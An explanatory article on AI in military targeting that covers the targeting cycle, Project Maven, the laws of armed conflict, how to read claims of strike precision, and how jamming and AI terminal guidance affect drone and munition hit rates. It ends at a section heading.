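# AI in precision weapons and fast targeting decisions in war

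## How a target is chosen and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find people and objects they may want to attack, to help officers decide whether and how to attack them, and to steer weapons in flight. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the reported use of AI in an American programme called Project Maven, in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and in Israel's war with Hamas. Most of this software searches video, satellite images and intercepted communications, marks whatever resembles a vehicle or a launcher, and gives suggestions to an officer, but does not fire weapons itself. Other software runs inside a missile or drone and keeps it on target during the last part of its flight.

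A strike is the last step in a procedure that involves many people, and any step can go wrong. An algorithm may misidentify a tractor as a launcher, an analyst may rely on an outdated record of a building's use, planners may undercount the families next door, or the weapon may miss. These failures can look alike from the outside, so one has to know the steps to tell them apart.

### The targeting cycle

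The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, in the light of the commander's aims and the means at hand. Bombing is one response among several; jamming is another. The American services share a single targeting cycle, the ordered steps from setting aims and finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases:

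1. *End state and commander's objectives.* The commander states what the operation should achieve.
2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Analysts study how the adversary's forces work as a system and propose targets. Intelligence agencies vet the evidence. The staff then validate each target: they ask whether striking it still serves the aims and whether the attack would be lawful. Some places go on a no-strike list instead.
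3. *Capabilities analysis.* Planners compare the available means and estimate how likely each is to work. For targets of concern they may also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* The commander approves all or part of the list, and the staff send orders to units.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* Units check the details they have received, plan the mission and carry it out.
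6. *Assessment.* Staff compare the result with the aim and decide what should follow.

In practice the phases overlap and repeat. They are also slower than people might expect from public talk of "machine-speed" war. The air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare and covers 24 hours of flying, so a headquarters often has about five of them at different stages at once.

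Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a potential target matters only to the extent that it enables an adversary capability that the commander needs to affect. The doctrine also distinguishes a target's physical features, which sensors can detect, from its function, which people usually cannot observe directly and have to infer, sometimes with considerable speculation. For example, a camera can show a long building with a wall around it, but somebody still has to infer whether it houses soldiers or patients, however good the camera is.

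### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan or an air tasking order. Dynamic targeting covers targets that forces find or confirm too late for that, along with planned targets whose status changes. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a bridge becomes urgent when enemy troops reach it sooner than expected. The U.S. Air Force therefore calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles.

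For dynamic targets, crews and staff work through a shorter sequence within the execution phase of the larger cycle. Soldiers call it the kill chain, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to *What is the kill chain*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, forces detect an object, establish exactly where it is and confirm its status, follow its movements, choose a means of attack, use the weapon, and check whether they need to strike again. "Target" is a verb here, meaning to choose the means of attack.

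Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ, at least on paper, only in timing. The law, the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may fight) and the need to identify the target apply to both. But a dynamic attack may leave only minutes for the whole sequence, and the U.S. Air Force advises commanders to consider procedures that let staff perform the steps simultaneously. This saves time, but checks done at the same time cannot easily build on each other's results. The doctrine also warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", striking what comes up without asking what the strike is for. Any tool that supplies targets faster makes this warning more pressing, although the warning itself is not about AI.

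### Three uses of AI

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that "military AI" is too broad a label for useful debate, because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. When judging a strike, it helps to distinguish between AI that recognizes objects, AI that supports decisions, and AI inside the weapon that guides it.

Developers train a recognition model on large numbers of labelled images, and the model then marks the parts of new sensor images that resemble what it has learned, such as tanks, artillery or people. This helps with finding, fixing and tracking. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes a platform called Avengers, trained on five million annotated frames from military missions, that scans more than 100,000 video streams a month. According to the ministry, Avengers identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. The ministry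 gives no false-alarm rate, and without one a reviewer cannot tell how far to trust any single mark.

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to sort data and suggest targets, priorities or plans to people who decide on the use of force. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that such software can describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend an action. Militaries have had computerised decision aids since the 1970s. The older ones followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input, for instance when calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The newer ones learn patterns from data, which makes them more adaptable but much harder to inspect. Blanchard and Bruun find reported or likely near-term uses in drawing up target lists, in execution and in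 assessment, and regard help with a campaign's overall aims as mostly an aspiration. Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to score individuals as possible targets, is an AI decision-support system. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some cases it seems to weaken it.

AI can help a weapon recognise and follow its target during terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of its flight before the explosion. Wood and colleagues describe two versions of what manufacturers call "last mile" autonomy. In one, people set the parameters beforehand and the weapon makes the final selection, as some long-range anti-ship missiles do among a group of vessels. In the other, an operator controls the drone until the connection fails, and software then finishes the approach. Ukrainian firms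 have developed the second version because Russian jamming often cuts the connection.

Some of these weapons are autonomous weapon systems, meaning that once activated they select and attack targets without further human intervention. A missile that only follows the vehicle its operator has picked is not an autonomous weapon, even if its software is sophisticated. Autonomous weapons do not need to use AI, and some classifications include landmines.

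Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An investigator therefore examines an autonomous weapon's design limits and the decision to launch it, but for decision support examines whether the user could challenge or discard the suggestion. The same machine can belong to either category. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages on its own.

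### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Google was the original technology partner. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war", and Google withdrew in 2018.

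The early algorithms performed poorly. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, says the military wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart. Microsoft, one of the contractors, judged finer categories too difficult and settled for two, people and vehicles. Some objects in the footage were as small as three pixels. Manson cautions that this case is weak evidence about today's algorithms, and she dates much of the improvement to 2022, when the United States used them to help Ukraine find Russian equipment. The case is still useful for judging claims of accuracy, because a detector can label every person correctly as a "person" without helping to establish who they are.

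Most people now use "Maven" to mean the Maven Smart System, the US military's data and targeting platform, built by the American data-analysis company Palantir. Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war". Much of the AI inside it comes from other firms, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Tom's Hardware reports that in Palantir's public demonstrations, the platform draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. It outlines possible targets in one colour and friendly forces and no-strike zones in another. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to each target. Maven combines recognition with decision support, and a mistake in one data source can pass through several steps before a person sees the result.

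Language models came later. Maven uses Anthropic's large language model, Claude, according to a March 2026 Reuters report that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Reuters called this a complication because the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the model's safety limits. Wood and colleagues mention uses for language models that differ from the work of detectors, such as drafting reports, producing briefings and explaining a situation in prose. The errors can differ too. An analyst can check the image to see whether a detector has put a box around the wrong truck, whereas a language model may write a smooth summary that drops the one sentence that expressed doubt in the original.

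The programme has grown quickly. Palantir's first Maven Smart System contract, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also moved its administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the services.) Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, the highest level of US operational headquarters,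 already had the system by then. The department's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

The number of people who use Maven is less clear. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Manson, speaking between those dates, put the number at more than 25,000 accounts. The counts may use different definitions of a user. Either way, many of the people now seeing Maven's output are probably fairly new to it.

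### The three legal duties

The law of armed conflict governs every attack, whatever software helped prepare it. The fullest written version of its rules on attack is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol and disputes parts of its wording, but it accepts the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding.

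Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at military targets. The people they may target are enemy fighters, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the hostilities. An object is a military target if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A school is a civilian object, though it can lose its protection while troops fire from it. If doubt remains about a person's status, or about whether troops are using a place such as a school or a house, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that the person or place is civilian. Distinction also rules out weapons and methods that forces cannot aim at a specific military target.

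Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect from the information available before the attack, so judging the attack includes examining that information. Blanchard and Bruun observe that if a decision-support system gives a false picture of where civilians are, its user may misjudge the risk to them.

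Precautions put the other duties into practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a crew under fire can do less than a headquarters that has had a building on its target list for a month.

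### The promise and the worry

People who support AI in targeting often begin by pointing to human error. Manson told Democracy Now! that Maven's backers "hoped that AI could deliver accuracy, protect civilians and protect U.S. troops". One person she spoke to said that the United States regularly makes mistakes in war, and several of those involved saw the project as a way to make fewer. An older argument is that a more accurate weapon can do its job with a smaller charge, and so with less damage to its surroundings.

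Speed is the other promised benefit, and officials speak of it with more confidence. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 war with Iran and called the result "magic on the battlefield". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that coordinating fire by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or more, and it treats the time from detection to engagement as "the primary measure of overall battlefield effectiveness". These officials run or buy the systems they praise, and their figures don't show whether the targets were the right ones.

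Critics worry that the same speed multiplies errors. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project on AI in war, describes militaries as "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If only one in a hundred were wrong (a rate chosen for illustration), somebody would have to catch ten mistaken recommendations every hour. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part in the deadly strike on a girls' school in Iran.

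The second worry is whether a person would catch the system's mistakes. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a human makes the final decision to engage. Critics rarely deny that a person gives the final approval, but they doubt that the person is still making the decision. Wood and colleagues fear that target recommendations let people "offload the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets". Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. They write that this can leave the human "a passive approver of system recommendations".

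## Checking what a claim of higher precision measures

Supporters of AI in targeting say that it will make strikes more precise. "Precise" can mean any of four things:

- The weapon lands near its aim point.
- The aim point is where the object is.
- The object is what the attackers believe it to be.
- The information is still current when the weapon arrives.

A strike can meet three of these four conditions and still kill the wrong people, so a claim of higher precision means little unless the reader knows which condition has improved.

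Military and legal sources define "precision" differently. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) defines it as how closely repeated measurements cluster together, and "accuracy" as how close they come to the true value. In *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (2005), the international lawyer Schmitt uses "accuracy" to mean a weapon's ability to hit its aim point, and "precision" to mean the whole process of locating and identifying a target, striking it accurately and in time, and finding out whether the strike worked. A lawyer can therefore be right to call a strike imprecise even if the manufacturer is right to call the bomb precise.

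### Where the weapon lands

The usual measure of a weapon's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its shots land. If a weapon has a CEP of 5 metres, half of its shots land more than 5 metres from the aim point.

To work out how far the other half stray, one has to assume something about their spread. The textbook assumption is a circular normal distribution: the north-south and east-west errors are independent, follow the same bell curve and average zero. If each has a standard deviation of σ, the share of shots that miss by more than a distance r is e^(−r²/2σ²). At the CEP that share is one half by definition, which fixes σ and leaves a simple formula:

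share within r = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 5 metres, half the shots land within 5 metres, about 94% within 10 metres and 99.8% within 15 metres.

Real weapons do not always follow this curve. If one shot in 20 loses guidance and lands 200 metres away, while the rest behave as above, the CEP rises only from 5 metres to about 5.2, because it is a median and hardly depends on how far the worst shots go. Those shots are the ones that could hit a family living 200 metres from the target, so a tester should also ask for the failure rate and the 95% radius. CEP also leaves out the size of the blast.

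Engineers have already made great progress on this part of the problem. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) reports that an American B-17 bomber in the Second World War had a CEP of roughly 3,300 feet (1 kilometre), and that it took about 9,000 bombs to have a good chance of destroying a small target. A modern bomb with a satellite-guidance kit has a CEP of less than 20 feet (6 metres).

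### Where the target is

A weapon that flies perfectly to the wrong coordinates still misses. Target location error is the distance between a target's recorded position and its true one, and the U.S. Air Force treats the total error of a strike as a statistical combination of this distance and the weapon's own errors. If both follow the circular normal curve and are independent, the textbook rule is to add their squares:

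combined error = √(weapon error² + location error²)

Suppose the weapon's CEP is 5 metres and the location error, also stated as a 50% radius, is 12 metres. The typical miss from both errors combined is then 13 metres. Replacing the weapon with one that has a CEP of 2 metres cuts the weapon's error by more than half but shortens the typical miss by less than a metre, to 12.2 metres.

The Air Force guide gives weapon accuracy at 50% probability and map accuracy at 90%, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Under the textbook curve, a weapon with a CEP (50% radius) of 5 metres has a 90% radius of about 9 metres, which makes it as accurate as a coordinate listed at 9 metres. Coordinates with many digits can also be less accurate than they look. In the guide's example, an analyst can measure an object in an image to within six inches but know its position on the ground only to within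 100 feet. Weapons that recognise their target in the last seconds of flight depend less on coordinates, but they add recognition errors.

In 2003, American forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders with accurate bombs but imprecise information about where the leaders were. Human Rights Watch (2003) found that 50 such strikes killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. The forces had relied on intercepted satellite-phone calls, which located the caller only to within 100 metres. The caller could therefore have been anywhere in an area of 31,400 square metres, as the group notes in a passage that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints. If every spot in that circle was equally likely, a bomb that hit the exact centre would land within 10 metres of the caller one time in a hundred.

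The Pentagon said that other sources supported the phone signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. Human Rights Watch judged that supporting intelligence inadequate. Schmitt instead attributes the failures to "perishable" intelligence, which goes out of date quickly, rather than to errors in location. Both explanations may be right, and a more precise bomb would not have fixed either problem.

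### What the target is, and whether it has changed

In Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed Red Cross warehouses by mistake. Markham and Schmitt write that the missiles landed exactly where the crews aimed them and that the failure was in the targeting process.

Before firing, American ground troops in Iraq in 2003 needed "positive identification", which their rules defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. The definition contains no number, so one officer might take it to mean 80% and another 99%. A vendor therefore cannot show that a system meets the standard just by quoting a success rate.

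An identification can also be right when an analyst makes it and wrong by the time of the attack. This can happen within minutes, as when a vehicle drives off, or over years, as it did before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports, based on officials' accounts of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility long after walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared in satellite images.

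There is some evidence on how often each kind of failure occurs. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* about 30 cases of unintended damage in NATO's air war over Kosovo, in which aircraft dropped more than 24,000 bombs and missiles. In ten cases, the weapon damaged its intended target but also killed civilians. In three, people had identified the wrong target, and in two, hardware had failed. One was the bombing of the Chinese embassy, and the Pentagon had not yet established the cause of the remaining 14. Hardware therefore accounted for only two of the six wrong hits that Hamre could explain, but these are early figures from one of the forces that did the bombing, and the 14 open cases could change that share.

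The four conditions are limited because they cover only the target, not the people next to it. The ten cases in which the weapon did hit its target point to this limit. In one, a passenger train reached a railway bridge just as a guided bomb did. The bridge was the intended target and was where the planners thought it was, and the bomb hit it.

### Combining the four conditions

A strike hits what its planners meant to hit only if all four conditions hold. If the conditions are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance that all four hold. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

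| | Identity | Location | Still current | Weapon accuracy | All four hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Better weapon | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 80% |
| Better identification | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 84% |

Four conditions that each look respectable leave almost a quarter of strikes with something wrong. (Not all of these would kill civilians, since a bomb may land on empty ground or on some other military object.)

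Each improvement cuts its own kind of failure by four-fifths, with weapon failures falling from 5 in 100 to 1 and wrong identifications from 10 in 100 to 2. But over 1,000 strikes, the better weapon makes about 32 more strikes succeed and better identification about 69, because there were more wrong identifications to begin with. Even a weapon that never missed would raise the overall success rate to only 81%.

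### When the errors are linked

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong. With the same starting figures, the share of strikes in which all four conditions hold could be as low as 75%, if every failure falls on a different strike, or as high as 90%, if the failures fall on the same strikes. Links between errors can therefore make the share higher than the figure we get by multiplying. They also change which improvements are worth making. If weapons miss only on strikes that already had the wrong target, a more accurate weapon would not raise the share.

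A second review helps less when both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose each reviewer catches nine in ten wrong targets. If they work from separate evidence, one wrong target in 100 gets past both. If they consult the same faulty record, the second reviewer may catch nothing that the first one missed, and one in ten gets through.

According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the intended target of the 1999 bombing was legitimate: the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. An intelligence officer had its street address, but none of the three maps at hand showed the building. The officer estimated its position with a land-navigation method that was too rough for bombing, and mistook the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres away, for the headquarters.

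Staff then searched several databases for embassies and other protected places nearby and found none, because the databases still listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Later reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with the ones an analyst had entered in a database, which the CIA's director called "a circular process". Senior officers assumed that somebody had located the target properly, and the bomber crew followed its instructions exactly. Hamre says that the target folder did not show the officers how the target had been located.

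It is hard to say which of the four conditions failed here. The mistake could be classed as a location error of 300 metres or as a wrong identification of the building under the aim point, and nobody noticed it because the address was outdated. Multiplying separate probabilities for these failures would make little sense, because they were partly the same mistake.

The one check that might have worked came from outside the process. An intelligence officer who had heard of the target by chance remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away, and telephoned colleagues three days before the strike. His doubts were useful because he was not relying on the shared databases, but they never reached the senior managers who could have stopped the strike.

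A platform that merges many sources deserves the same suspicion. Five sources that agree are strong evidence if they observed the site separately, but weak evidence if four of them copied the fifth. A fault in a shared database or model can also affect many targets at once, so a low average error rate may hide a week with many errors.

### What the claims refer to

Hamre told Congress that the system for locating targets had apparently worked for 99.9% of them. That figure is based on one known error in about 900 targets. It measures only whether the system located targets correctly, and it counts only the errors that somebody noticed. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never come to light, unlike a strike on an embassy, which leads a government to complain.

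Much of the official praise for AI is about speed and volume rather than any of the four conditions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "we need to make better decisions faster with data", according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Maven is now used for logistics and budgeting as well as targeting, and his remark could apply to any of them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, likewise said that AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information rapidly. The count of 13,000 targets struck in Iran measures output. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that armed forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible.

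Speed can improve precision in one sense, because a target has less time to move before the weapon arrives. It doesn't correct a record that was already years out of date, and it can cause other errors. In the invented example, suppose faster work raises the chance that the information is current from 95% to 99%, but hurried analysts identify the target correctly 85% of the time instead of 90%. All four conditions then hold in 76% of strikes, slightly fewer than before.

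Other claims do fit one of the conditions. A manufacturer's CEP concerns weapon accuracy, and the Ukrainian defence ministry's 70% figure for its Avengers software concerns recognising equipment. Neither figure supports the general claim that strikes have become more precise. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate.

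Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, find the promise of better targeting and fewer human errors reasonable on the surface, provided that developers follow rigorous engineering practice. Citing reports from Gaza, they argue that this has not happened, and they warn that developers may optimise for technical performance instead of legal compliance. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, goes further and warns that any advertised success rate could be deceptive, because some systems keep learning from new data and their error rates shift. This objection is strongest for software that changes in use. Testers can measure the error rate of a fixed model, but the result may not hold in a different war.

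### Questions to put to a claim of precision

- Which of the four conditions has improved, and compared with what?
- If the figure is a distance, does it cover 50% of shots or 90%? Does it include target location error, and did the testers count the weapons that failed completely?
- If the figure is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
- How did anyone find out which strikes or identifications were wrong? Did they examine a sample of all of them, or only those that drew complaints?
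- Were the test conditions like the place where the force will use the system, including its weather, its buildings and an enemy who hides?
- How old was the latest information about the target, and did anyone look again before the attack?
- Do the people and systems that check a target use separate evidence, or do they all go back to the same record?
- What happened to the other three conditions while this one improved?

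## Checking AI guidance inside the weapon

Guidance used to affect only one of the four conditions, whether the weapon lands near its aim point. Image-recognition software can also change which object the weapon is heading for, because it has to find the target again in each new frame of video. Testers therefore need to know both how often the weapon hits an object and how often that object is the one a person chose.

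### From lasers to image recognition

With laser guidance, someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the weapon steers towards the reflected light. The weapon can follow a moving vehicle as long as that person keeps the laser on the vehicle, but cloud, smoke and dust interfere with the beam.

After the 1991 war with Iraq, the American armed forces wanted a precision weapon that worked in all weather, according to *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI. The result was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), which uses GPS satellite signals to steer a bomb to a set of coordinates, so it works through cloud. But the bomb will hit those coordinates even if a target vehicle has driven off. An enemy can also jam the GPS signals by drowning them out with radio noise.

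Small drones added the problem of the lost link. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, and can follow a moving target until jamming or a hill cuts the connection. Even a working connection can deliver the picture a few seconds late, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. (CSIS is a Washington think tank. It published the report in March 2025, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.)

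In AI terminal guidance, software on the drone finds the target in the camera's picture and corrects the course. The last part of the flight then needs neither satellites nor a pilot, and the drone can follow a moving target. But the software can lose the chosen object and steer accurately towards a different one.

### How much accuracy jamming took away

The best-known figures concern Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS. They come from confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained and described in a report, which the Sun Journal reprinted in May 2024. In early 2023, more than half of the shells hit their targets, but the share fell below 10% over the next several months. The Ukrainian assessors blamed Russian jamming, and Ukraine's military stopped using the shell that year.

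The assessors counted the hits that observers saw, and warned that the later figure was uncertain because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and many of those went unobserved. In a hypothetical case where observers watch 20 shells land and see one hit, the true hit rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, at 95% confidence.

Other accounts also describe a decline but give different numbers. Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes press reports that Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur's success rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times article based on two confidential Ukrainian reports, one of which the New York Times had seen. This article makes it more likely that the Post described the documents correctly,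 but both newspapers relied on the same Ukrainian research, so it isn't a second measurement.

In April 2024 Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that a new ground-launched weapon had failed in Ukraine partly because of jamming, according to Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024). The Sun Journal reported that he also blamed tactics and logistics, so not all of the weapon's failures are evidence of jamming.

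Jamming affected some weapons much more than others. Within weeks of JDAM's first use in Ukraine in February 2023, jammed bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The Americans delivered an improved version in May, but Russia adapted, and the hit rate reached a low in July. It still stayed above 60% for much of the year. The assessments found that nearly 90% of GBU-39s, another American bomb, hit their targets.

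Some weapons clearly lost most of their accuracy when jammed, but a buyer would not have learned this from the specifications. A CEP measured on a test range without jamming does not show how accurate a weapon is when jammed, and a yearly average can obscure a month of poor accuracy. A hit rate also counts a miss of 20 metres the same as a miss of 1.2 kilometres, although the difference matters to people living around the target.

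### Claimed hit rates with and without AI

The case for AI terminal guidance in Ukraine rests on a few figures from CSIS, a developer who spoke to the Kyiv Independent, and an unnamed official whom Reuters quoted in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main finding | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
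| CSIS, elsewhere in the report | 10–15% for most small FPV drones, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | Front-line drone operators |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Yaroslav Azhnyuk, on preliminary results from one brigade using his own product |
| GZERO Media | 30–50% | Around 80%, as a prediction | An unnamed Ukrainian official |

None of these figures comes from an independent test. CSIS supports its main finding with its interviewees' agreement on the figures, which is weaker evidence than a count of launches and hits. CSIS also interviewed Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, a company that makes guidance modules, so CSIS's 70–80% and the brigade's 80% may come partly from the same person. The official's 80% was a forecast.

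The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting figure. CSIS describes it as three to four times, but going from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. For skilled pilots, who start at 30–50%, the improvement would be 1.4 to 2.7 times. The software may well help beginners much more than experts, and CSIS says it reduces the skill a pilot needs.

People have built larger claims on these. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%, and calls the result "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That figure is hard to reproduce. If half the drones in a fleet become four times as likely to hit, the fleet makes 2.5 times as many hits. For a twelve-fold increase, the fleet would also have to grow nearly fivefold.

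Operators told CSIS they expect current systems to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning a drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. A strike can therefore count as a hit even if the tank still works.

Terminal guidance can only help a drone that gets close enough to see its target. Suppose 100 drones take off, 50 get that close, and 15 hit. Perfect terminal guidance would raise the hits to 50. For it to produce 75 hits by itself, at least 75 drones must already have been getting close enough, with pilots missing with at least four out of five of them. That's possible, but some of the improvement probably has another cause. CSIS credits the gain to "autonomous navigation", which also includes software that keeps a drone on course earlier in the flight.

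### The sceptical evidence, and what changed in 2026

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. The institute, an American research group, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing drones with image recognition for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. On the small quadcopters used at the front, he said, it had trouble following moving targets, and crews struggled to get these drones close enough to a target in the first place.

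Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says "They can't hit moving trucks yet", which contradicts companies that told CSIS their systems could strike moving vehicles. Both sides may be describing what they saw, since CSIS warns that target recognition performs well in controlled conditions but gets worse in war.

Russia had similar trouble. In combat footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. This should worry a tester more than an ordinary miss, because the drone was still steering and might have hit a civilian car on a busier road.

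Claims about camouflage also conflict. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the things that confuse recognition software, but also says that AI counters them. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, says computer vision helps find camouflaged equipment that people struggle to see, according to 24 Канал's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте* ("Fedorov reveals how AI is already fighting at the front"). The Institute for the Study of War notes that footage of the Lancet-3 did not show it going after camouflaged targets. Showing that AI has solved the problem would require a detection rate for hidden vehicles and the number of false alarms. Neither Fedorov nor CSIS gives a detection rate.

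Both armies' slow adoption of AI guidance is only weak evidence against the claims made for it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Both sides instead expanded their use of fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a cable that jamming doesn't affect. One might expect armies to buy an inexpensive module faster if it really made drones four times as likely to hit, but the institute also reports that Ukraine was short of money, computing power and specialists.

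By 2026 the "not at scale" verdict was out of date, at least for Ukraine. Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) reported that experts had told the BBC that Ukraine was using AI-enabled Hornet drones against supply vehicles far behind the front. Nick Brown, of the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area. In October 2026, РБК-Україна's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* ("Drone swarms and 'smart' navigation") reported that Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and machine vision to strike targets.

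These reports show much wider use, and strikes on supply vehicles suggest that moving targets have become less of a problem. The reports provide less evidence about accuracy. Analysts told the BBC that the drones strike more accurately, but Teslova's article gives no hit rate, and a count of systems does not show how often any of them hits the right vehicle.

### Holding a target and choosing one

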